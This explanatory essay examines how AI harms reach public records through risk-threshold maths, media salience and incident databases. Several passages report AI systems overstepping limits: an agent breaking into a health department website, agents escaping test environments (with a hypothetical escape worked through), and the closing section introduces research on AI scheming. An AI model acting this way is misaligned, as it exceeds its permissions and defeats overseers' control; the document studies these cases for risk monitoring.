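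Foresight professionals seem to value AI mainly for its speed. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* describes a mid-2025 survey of 167 of them, two-thirds of whom already used AI in their work. As its benefits, 39 per cent named saving time and only 7 per cent named better quality and scope. Some worried that models rely on English-language and Western sources and so hide weak signals from elsewhere. If so, adding more agents would lengthen the list of signals without filling that gap.

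### Where to put the cut-off

The conservation panel stopped at 15 issues and the UN panel at 20, presumably because readers can't take in many more. Signal detection theory offers a less arbitrary way to set the cutoff. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as telling an aircraft from noise on a radar screen.

Suppose that every sign gets a score for how dangerous it looks. Signs of real dangers tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, so every cut-off leads to some misses and some false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable that score is for a real sign than for one with no danger behind it. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a scanner should flag a sign when

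**likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)**

where p is the share of signs that are real. The reasoning is short. It's worth flagging a sign if the chance that it's real, times the cost of a miss, is greater than the chance that it isn't, times the cost of a false alarm. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a sign is real are p to (1 − p). Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after looking, and rearranging gives the formula.

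In an invented example, a team has 10,000 signs, of which 100 are real, so (1 − p)/p is 99. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1.5 for the real signs and 0 for the others. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag signs with a likelihood ratio above 9.9, which means a score above 2.28. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the required ratio falls to 0.99 and the cut-off to 0.74.

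The table gives total costs, counting one false alarm as 1.

| Policy | Real dangers caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flag scores above 2.28 | about 22 | about 112 | about 890 | about 7,930 |
| Flag scores above 0.74 | about 78 | about 2,260 | about 2,490 | about 4,510 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

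When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best filter misses 78 of every 100 real dangers. The looser cut-off would have been about two and a half times as bad as throwing the whole list away unread. So a strict filter can be rational, and a long list of missed dangers doesn't prove that the team using it was negligent.

The formula also shows why people can disagree about a threshold while agreeing on the facts. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a sign is worth flagging when it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being real. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 101. Suppose two people agree that a sign has a 3 per cent chance of being real. The one who uses the first threshold should not flag it, and the one who uses the second should.

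People rarely state how much a false alarm or a missed risk would harm them, and the harm often differs from person to person. At the AI company, a false alarm delays the head of product's release, while users bear the harm from most misses. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers, governments and other rule-makers. A developer that sets its own threshold may therefore set it too high for everyone else, even if it estimates every probability correctly. Legislators also set a threshold when they decide which incidents companies must report, and how harmful they consider false alarms may depend on how often past regulation proved unnecessary.

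Some disputes about thresholds are about facts. Someone who trusts the forecasters would disagree about p with someone who trusts the 272 experts, even if they agreed on how bad each outcome would be.

Better scoring can achieve more than moving the cut-off. If real signs scored 2.5 higher on average instead of 1.5, and a miss still counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off would catch about 63 real dangers with about 150 false alarms. Making the list longer can mean catching fewer real dangers. Suppose AI agents add another 10,000 signs, of which only 20 are real. If the team can't tell the two sources apart, its best cut-off rises to 2.62 and it catches about 16 real dangers, fewer than before. The team would do better to keep the agents' signs on a separate list.

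### Where the model fails

In practice nobody knows p, the share of signs that are real, and the best cut-off depends heavily on it. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 5 per cent of signs are real, the best cut-off is 1.18 and the team catches about 63 per cent of the real ones. If only 0.1 per cent are real, the best cut-off is 3.82 and the team catches about 1 per cent. Teams can't easily learn p from experience, because they mostly investigate the signs they flagged and hear little more about the rest.

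A deeper problem is how to estimate the likelihood ratio. A radar operator has learned from thousands of aircraft what one looks like on the screen, but nobody has seen even one AI catastrophe on the scale that Saeri and colleagues asked about. When a sign is unlike any before it, there are no past cases to show how often real dangers look like that. Experts can still score the sign, but the score may mostly reflect how strange it seems to them. If they score strange signs low, the most novel dangers will get the same scores as noise, and no cut-off will separate them. This is a good argument for wild cards, which let a few signs through on grounds other than their average score.

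The example also treats all misses as equally bad. A team could weight each sign by how bad it would be to miss it, which is roughly what impact scores are for, but extreme stakes give strange results. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is −2.33 and the team should flag about 99 per cent of the list. No team could investigate 9,900 signs properly. If it has time for only 134, it should take the 134 with the highest scores, and it will catch about 22 real dangers, the same number as with the strict filter. With that limit, someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose the same signs as someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad, though they would disagree about whether to hire more investigators.

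## Salience: why dramatic events draw more attention

Scanners can score only the signs that reach them, and signs of AI harm often arrive as news. A journalist has then already judged them worth a story before an expert scores them. The usual account of how this distorts the list is that editors choose some events over others, and readers and officials then judge how common events are by how easily they remember them.

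### What editors choose

An editor with room for one story would choose the ChatGPT lawsuit over the lender's scoring error. The lawsuit is new, and it has a bereaved mother whom readers can picture and a famous company to blame, while the scoring error has none of these. Nieman Lab (2019) makes a similar point about kidney disease, the cause of death that the media most underrepresented. Readers who expect updates by the minute want single events, such as a murder, and kidney disease gives reporters little new to cover.

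Causes of death are a good test of news selection because official statistics show how many people die of each. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) counted the deaths from 41 causes reported in the daily newspaper of Eugene, Oregon, over 184 days in alternate months of 1975. Nineteen of the causes never appeared, including diabetes, which killed about 39,000 Americans a year. The newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes, which killed about 90 Americans a year. It also reported nearly ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common.

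Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found much the same in a 1979 newspaper study. In a passage that the website *Charting Death* quotes, they report about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. The passage also puts deaths from disease at almost 1,000 times those from homicide. That figure should probably be 100, because the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of about 92.

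Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* describes a newer study by Calvin Isch of the University of Pennsylvania, in which homicide and terrorism still overshadow, in news coverage, the chronic diseases that cause 70 per cent of American deaths.

### What people conclude from the news

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It works well when people remember a representative sample of events, which they don't if their examples come from newspapers.

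Lichtenstein and colleagues showed pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. They asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and by how much. Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only about one participant in five chose stroke. Most of the students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many.

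In another experiment, students estimated the number of deaths directly. The table gives typical estimates (geometric means) from 39 students who knew only that motor accidents killed about 50,000 people a year.

| Cause | Actual US deaths a year | Students' typical estimate | Deaths reported in the Eugene paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 690 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,900 | 770 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,900 | 8,400 | 278 |
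| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,700 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 39,000 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,000 | 10,700 | 12 |

These figures combine two errors. The first, which salience can't explain, is that the students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whatever the cause, so they put even homicide at less than half its true level. The second is that they underestimated some common causes much more than others. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but they estimated that it killed a quarter as many. This second error had a correlation of just under 0.6 with the number of deaths reported in the newspaper. In a later experiment, people could not correct their errors even after Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned them about the likely sources of those errors.

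The study became a textbook example of media coverage distorting people's judgement, but only its finding about the coverage has held up. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that measured both coverage and judgements. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets. On a list of 41 causes, a dramatic cause ranks about ten places higher in media coverage than an equally common undramatic one. In people's estimates the difference is about one place, and the pooled data favour no difference by roughly seven to one. People's estimates tracked the deaths of people they knew, and they apparently discounted what they had seen in the news.

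The two later studies were small, with 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur co-authored both. Still, this result is a problem for anyone who argues that the public has a distorted picture of AI risk because newspapers do.

This may not carry over to AI, however. Most people have relatives with diabetes or heart disease, so they can compare the news with what they have seen. Hardly anyone has a friend who was harmed by a rogue AI agent, and someone whose friend was denied a loan because of a faulty score wouldn't know that was the reason. Without experience of their own, people may rely on the news more for AI than for illness. This is a guess, as none of the three studies asked about technology.

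News coverage can also shift officials' priorities even when they judge correctly how common each danger is. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't change how much help disaster victims need, so Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that relief depended on coverage and that the Games had crowded the coverage out. They also estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of television coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one. An official may know that famine kills more people than volcanoes do and still spend more time on a volcano because people are calling about it.

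### When the reaction becomes news

News coverage of an event often leads to protests, lawsuits or new laws, and journalists report those too, which brings more reaction. Roger Kasperson and colleagues named this process "social amplification of risk" in 1988. It can turn a small accident into one with enormous consequences for an industry. But if nobody covers a harm, nobody protests, and journalists have no reaction to report.

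The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AIM*, can list the reaction to a dramatic event as an incident too. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. In November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an AI safety regulator in response, and the monitor listed the announcement as an incident because the breach behind it had done harm.

The OECD monitor also records warnings. Of the 17 newest entries it displayed in mid-September 2026, seven recorded somebody's warning, proposal or promise. One was a speech by China's minister of state security, and another was an appeal from the UN's human rights chief. Two entries from the same day concerned the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanting to slow AI development, and may well describe the same news. The monitor classes such entries as hazards because the speaker has described a plausible harm.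 It will therefore record more hazards in a frightening month simply because more people are talking about possible harms.

Something similar may be happening at the AI Incident Database. One of its roundups described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and The Guardian covered that analysis in February 2026. In the next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) observes that deepfake scams "remain prominent in reporting" and are therefore prominent in what the database takes in. If the Guardian article led other journalists to look for deepfake scams, some of the reports the database has collected are a result of its own analysis. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it could be trivial, since there are plenty of real scams to find.

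### Which AI harms made the news

The AI subjects that interest journalists have changed several times. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, used software to group the news reports in the AI Incident Database by subject. Between 2015 and 2018, robots and self-driving cars were among the main subjects. By 2019 stories about robot mishaps had dwindled, and journalists were writing more about algorithms that affected whole populations, such as those that predict crime for the police. In 2023 ChatGPT and image generators became the main subjects. Only self-driving cars formed a clear group throughout.

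Reporters also covered biased policing algorithms, which do their harm gradually, so journalists don't care only about crashes. Chen and colleagues think the likely reason is that companies and governments had begun to use machine learning much more widely. But their method can't distinguish a change in events from a change in journalists' interests. Robots may have had fewer accidents after 2018, or reporters may no longer have considered another robot accident newsworthy.

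More recent figures have the same ambiguity. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article (Booth, 2026), reports in the database had already passed the 2024 total by October 2025. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, and reports of harm from chatbot use, including delusions, had also risen. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, but AI systems may not have discriminated less that year. Algorithmic discrimination was a new subject in 2019, and a reporter who proposes it now is competing with stories about deepfakes and chatbot delusions. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that present harms must not become "part of the background noise".

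The OECD's analysis of February 2026 tracked its 14 themes by their share of coverage. Shares allow for the growth of the whole record, but they can hide growth in a single theme. Suppose a monitor records 300 events in a month, 30 of them about privacy, and two years later records 900 in a month, 45 of them about privacy. Privacy's share has halved, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, so it counts as a declining theme even though the number of privacy events has risen by half.

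By the OECD's count, the monitor grew from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 in early December, or roughly 25 new entries a day. News about AI in general has grown at least as fast. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were a stable share of all AI-related events, and by the autumn the share had fallen, according to the monitor's page. So journalists don't seem to be turning towards harm in particular, and rising counts need not mean rising danger. But if the availability heuristic is right, the number of incident stories affects readers more than their share of AI news. Someone who comes across three times as many stories of AI going wrong will remember more of them, even if coverage of product launches has quadrupled.

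### From headlines to priorities

Critics of incident monitoring often have an argument like this in mind:

1. News coverage of AI harms follows newsworthiness more closely than it follows harm.
2. The organisations that monitor AI harms rely on news coverage.
3. Governments and funders set their priorities by what the monitors record.
4. Their priorities are therefore skewed towards newsworthy harms.

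Only the claim about monitors has direct evidence for AI, since the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both work from news reports.

The claim about coverage is inferred from other subjects. Lichtenstein and colleagues could show that a newspaper neglected diabetes because they had separate death counts to compare with its coverage, but nobody keeps a count of AI harms apart from the news. The people who run the databases believe the claim. Simon Mylius, who helped build a tool that sorts the AI Incident Database by type and severity of harm, told Booth that losses of privacy and other rights are less obvious in any one incident but add up to significant harm. He knows the data well and is probably right, but his judgement isn't a measurement. The OECD has called media-reported incidents "only the tip of the iceberg", which describes how much is missing but not which kinds of incident.

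The monitor does sometimes list diffuse harms. On 10 November 2026 it included the possible loss of 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, because the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency had warned about it. A slow harm can become news when somebody important makes a speech about it, since the speech is an event with a date, but the lender's customers have nobody to do that for them.

The claim about priorities is the weakest as it stands. The OECD wants its incident monitor to inform policy, but that isn't evidence that it does. Governments do react to dramatic events. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it produced sexualised images of real women and minors on a huge scale. In December 2026, the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* noted that discussion of AI risk had intensified after agents escaped from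 their testing environments. But ministers presumably heard about these events from the news or their own staff, and would have done so without an incident database.

The argument is therefore better without the monitors. Coverage affects priorities directly, as Eisensee and Strömberg found for disaster relief, and the databases are at most a second route. The argument still applies to some people much more than to others. Deepfake scams fill the incident records, but the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed weren't copying those records. They gave their highest severity scores to dangerous capabilities, an AI race, and weapons and cyberattacks.

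### When drama is informative

An event can matter for what it reveals as well as for the damage it does, so officials could be acting sensibly even if they spend more time on dramatic events than the harm alone would justify.

A hypothetical company tests AI agents in a sealed computer environment. Its engineers are 90 per cent sure that the environment is sound, meaning that an agent would escape in one run in 100,000. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is leaky, meaning that an agent would escape in one run in 100. In 1,000 runs, at least one agent escapes, looks around and does nothing. The chance of any escape in that many runs would be about 1 per cent if the environment were sound, but an escape would be almost certain if it were leaky. The escape is therefore about 100 times more probable if the environment is leaky, which raises the odds of a leak from 1:9 to about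 11:1. The engineers should now be 92 per cent sure that they have a serious problem, although nobody has been harmed.

By contrast, a police force that dealt with 10,000 deepfake scams last year will learn almost nothing from the next one about how common such scams are, though it may ruin a family and the police should investigate it. Someone scanning for new dangers therefore has good reason to spend time on the harmless escape instead. The break-in at the Australian health department could deserve its fame because it was informative, if few people had thought that an agent would do such a thing.

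Editors' taste for novelty is useful to a scanner because new events tend to be informative. But editors also favor stories with a sympathetic victim and an obvious culprit, which don't make an event any more informative. A deepfake of a film star gets more coverage than a deepfake of a shopkeeper, though a scanner learns the same from both. Slow harms can also be very informative. If an auditor found the lender's two missing points, every other lender with the same software would have reason to check its scores.

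### Whether one risk crowds out another

The argument about skewed priorities also assumes that attention is limited, so that time spent on a dramatic risk takes time away from a quiet one. People have disputed this assumption mainly in connection with existential risk, the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in reply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

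*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks into steps the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI does now. In one version, this talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then cause the distraction. The causation may run the other way, since ChatGPT could have brought in the investment, which could then have made people worry about extinction. More investment also doesn't have to mean less concern about present harms, as companies have shown a good deal of concern about those that damage their brands.

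Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would be similarly sensational across topics. Participants then rated various outcomes, including present harms such as bias and misinformation.

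If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who had just read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences. The figure in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
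|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and someone who had seen only that experiment might reasonably have believed the theory. But the fall didn't reappear in a larger repeat with 4,800 people. The headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, but participants still thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones.

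Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on message tests with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. Salience evidently depends less on a risk's scale than on how easily people can picture it, and losing a job is easier to picture than the death of everyone.

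Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence about opinions, but a rating scale doesn't make people choose between risks. A participant can give every risk ten out of ten, whereas a minister who spends a week on one problem has a week less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also compared existential risks with present ones, not dramatic harms with diffuse ones, and a present harm such as deepfake pornography can be very dramatic.

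Crowding out does happen when something is scarce. News programmes have a fixed length, and Eisensee and Strömberg found that disaster victims lost relief when the Olympics competed for coverage. For AI, the institutional evidence is thin and mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, which could be as long as its drafters liked, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs after the prominent warnings about extinction that spring. The UK's AI Safety Summit the following month had room for only a limited number of sessions. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth.

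## How an AI harm reaches a public record

A journalist can choose only among the AI harms that somebody has noticed, and a harm can still drop out of sight after the story appears. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages:

1. Detection: someone is able to notice the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
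4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: a database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definitions.

A harm has to pass all six. A shocking answer from an American chatbot probably will, because it goes viral and the company has to issue a statement. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that probably won't, which is very close to the lender's scoring error. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

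### Who can stop a harm at each stage

The lender's customers can't detect the two missing points because each sees only one refusal letter. Chatbot safety checks can miss harm for a similar reason. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, they examine replies one at a time, but a child may become dependent on a chatbot over several weeks without any single reply breaking a rule.

People who know they have been harmed may not know that an AI system was involved. Someone refused a loan, for example, would probably blame their own salary. Even when everyone knows about the system, the database's editors point out that it can be impossible to establish what would have happened without it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed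 to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It remains unclear when the faulty components became part of the decisions. Companies also have an interest in blaming someone else. When a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could tailor it to their own practice. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites this as one of several cases in which a developer shifted the blame.

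The company that runs a system is usually best placed to record what went wrong, but McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that it may have to hand over an honest written account of a harm to the people suing it, which gives it a good reason not to write one. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to it. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial whose result could affect about 2,000 similar lawsuits. The verdict is unlikely to have made company lawyers more willing to have harms recorded. Many companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

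Enough public pressure can apparently get a harm recorded even when the original evidence is missing. In 2023, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in New Jersey. Police recovered none of the images, but parents organised, legislators got involved, and the case became one of the most heavily documented in the AI Incident Database.

Disclosure can fail even if a good record exists. Governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism, for example, and a company may keep its files private. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liabilities. This might well make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record. McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, because collecting evidence that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits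 is politically much harder.

At the capture stage, someone has to send the story to a database, or a program has to find it. Richards and colleagues write that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media to the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those submissions come from reports in English.

The definition of an incident can also keep a harm out of a public record. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Li and colleagues therefore think that harms which accumulate over years, such as a loss of human creativity, are unlikely to appear in either. In practice, though, Paeth and colleagues say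 that the AI Incident Database does accept harms to society as a whole, such as YouTube's alleged tendency to recommend videos about election fraud to the people most inclined to believe them. They say these entries are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare with others.

### How moderate differences multiply

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 acute harms in a year, meaning sudden ones with an obvious victim, and 1,000 diffuse ones. The pass rates below are invented. Each is the share of harms that get past a stage, out of those that reach it.

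| Stage | Pass rate, acute | Acute harms left | Pass rate, diffuse | Diffuse harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 810 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 729 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 583 | 0.3 | about 14 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 467 | 0.3 | about 4 |
| Scope | 0.95 | 443 | 0.7 | about 3 |

An acute harm is never more than three times as likely as a diffuse one to pass any single stage. But these differences multiply across stages, so an acute harm is about 156 times as likely to reach the end, and acute harms make up more than 99 per cent of the finished record. This can happen without anyone in the process being especially biased.

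No single reform would fix the record. If people detected every diffuse harm, the database would still contain only about nine of them. If its editors accepted every diffuse harm that reached them, the number would rise from about three to four. Raising both detection and attribution to 0.9, the same as for acute harms, would bring it to about 26. On these figures, the databases' definitions, which critics often complain about, reduce the count the least.

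Doubling the pass rate at any one stage doubles the number of diffuse harms in the record, so reformers should start at the stage where doubling is easiest, which could be an early one. A regulator that required lenders to compare their scores by district, for example, would improve both detection and recording.

Pass rates measured across all diffuse harms can't simply be multiplied, because the same harms may pass several stages. If people noticed 30 per cent of diffuse harms, and those same harms were the 30 per cent that are easy to trace to an AI system, 300 out of 1,000 would pass both stages, whereas multiplying the rates would give 90. The overlap could be large, because a victim with money and a good lawyer has an advantage at nearly every stage. More harms would then get through the funnel than multiplication suggests, but they would mostly be harms to well-connected people.

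Mengesha and colleagues say that the biases at different stages multiply, but they don't estimate the rates, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI. The example shows how a record could become very lopsided even if no single bias is large, but the real ratio might be 10 or 1,000 rather than 156.

### Two ways of building a database

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor differ in who finds the news stories and who sorts them.

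| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Where entries come from | News articles, court documents and posts that people submit | News stories that a commercial service has grouped into events |
| Who sorts them | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Incidents | Hazards |
| Typical errors | Nobody submits the story, or one entry covers many harms | One harm gets several entries, or a general article counts as an event |

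By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors happen to read an article about an AI failure and send it in, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages using translation software. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people, most of them current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports.

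A few people do most of the work, so their interests and free time affect what the database contains. Seven of its incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit. One frequent contributor described to them searching for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor guide to how much coverage it got.

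The editors must also decide where one incident ends and another begins. The same model of car can crash many times for what may be the same reason, and news reports often give too little detail to tell the crashes apart. One entry covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A translation program may make the same offensive mistake for thousands of users. Paeth and colleagues describe a plan to list such repetitions as "variants" of a known incident, because writing a full entry for each would be impractical. In all these cases the database counts fewer harms than its sources mention.

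The OECD's monitor tends to make the opposite error. According to the OECD, a small language model first discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common label. This guards against a misleading summary, but it can also mislabel events. If one newspaper reports that a delivery robot injured a child and two others discuss how such robots might injure children, the event will count as a hazard rather than an incident.

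A model then compares the new event with the ten most similar entries to see whether it's already in the monitor. Articles can join an existing entry only during the first four days, and the OECD admits that later articles are likely to become separate events. The four-day limit suits a power cut or a car crash much better than a death that leads to a lawsuit, a ruling and a settlement, each months apart. The comparison should catch some of these duplicates, but evidently not all.

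Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 77 matches in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database gave 12 matches: six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers had provoked bad answers, and three general articles. The monitor has about ten times as many entries overall but yielded half as many individual cases. The comparison is rough, because they had to search the monitor through its website with filters for American events and certain kinds of harm. It also covers only one type of harm, which keeps returning to the news as court cases proceed.

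The monitor did better in a larger clean-up. *Whose Risks Count?* combined the monitor's records with those of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in September 2026. After removing hazards and merging duplicates, the researchers had 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came only from the monitor, so it did contain many events that the human contributors had missed.

Which errors matter depends on the user. Someone scanning for new kinds of harm can tolerate 20 entries about the same lawsuit, because the duplicates only waste time. Missing a harm is much worse for them, and a monitor that checks the world's news every day probably misses fewer. A researcher counting victims would prefer the slower database compiled by people.

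### What the records contain

Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has also tried to collect official responses from the companies responsible. Among its 962 incidents as of March 2025, Richards and colleagues found 163 reports, attached to 48 incidents, that editors had tagged as responses. About 97 per cent of these reports didn't meet the database's definition of a response, because they contained reactions from victims and legislators or a quotation that a journalist had obtained from the company. The record therefore consists almost entirely of what outsiders could find out.

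Richards and colleagues accept that the database reflects reporting behaviour more than how often harms occur, but argue that it is still useful for studying how society reacts. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involve deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for new laws, while many incidents at famous technology companies got no formal response. This conclusion depends less on a representative sample, though it still comes only from incidents that somebody thought worth submitting.

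The 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* all involve children, and 1,143 of them come from the OECD's monitor. The most common harms to individual children were sexualised depictions (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131). Given the study's warning about slow harms, this ranking shows only what surfaces in public reports. Some categories in its coding scheme had no incidents, including desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material. That may be because AI rarely has this effect. The effect could also be widespread but missing from the reports because nobody can say when it happened.

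Some slow harms are recorded, though. Addiction and compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents, more than any other psychological harm in the study. A lawsuit or an official investigation may have given many of them a date, but this is a guess, because the researchers didn't record how each incident became public.

Classifying a slow harm by its outcome can also hide how it developed. In one incident, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of growing attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The researchers assigned each incident only one harm to the individual, and for this one they chose loss of life. They did record the chatbot's misleadingly human design as the main failure, but a reader looking only at the harms would see a sudden event. If the boy had become just as dependent but survived, his case might never have entered a database. The researchers also had no child's own account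 of any incident, only accounts from journalists, litigants, regulators and companies.

Company filings are another possible source, because US law requires listed companies to disclose material risks to investors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* tested whether these filings covered the kinds of harm that AI systems went on to cause. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a company's filings from before the event with its next filings afterwards. In half of these incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after.

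The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Two incidents in November 2024 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the difference. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings already covered that general type of risk. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, a type of risk the filings did not cover before or after the incident.

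Company filings seem to leave out harms to society in particular, most likely because such harms rarely cost the company anything. To check whether the gap arose only because companies disclose few types of risk, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance alone, earlier filings would have covered 29 per cent of the harms to society, but they actually covered 1 per cent.

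The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But a matching disclosure may only warn about the type of risk, and companies reported the incident itself in just 33 of the 1,901 cases. When a company had disclosed the risk type both before and after an incident, it usually left the passage unchanged or revised it only in general terms. The study started from incidents that were already in public databases, so it can't show whether filings reveal harms that reporters missed.

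### Searching what users post

Users of AI systems often post screenshots when something strange happens. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched these posts for scheming. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. Searching public material this way, known as open-source intelligence, lets researchers find events that no journalist has written about.

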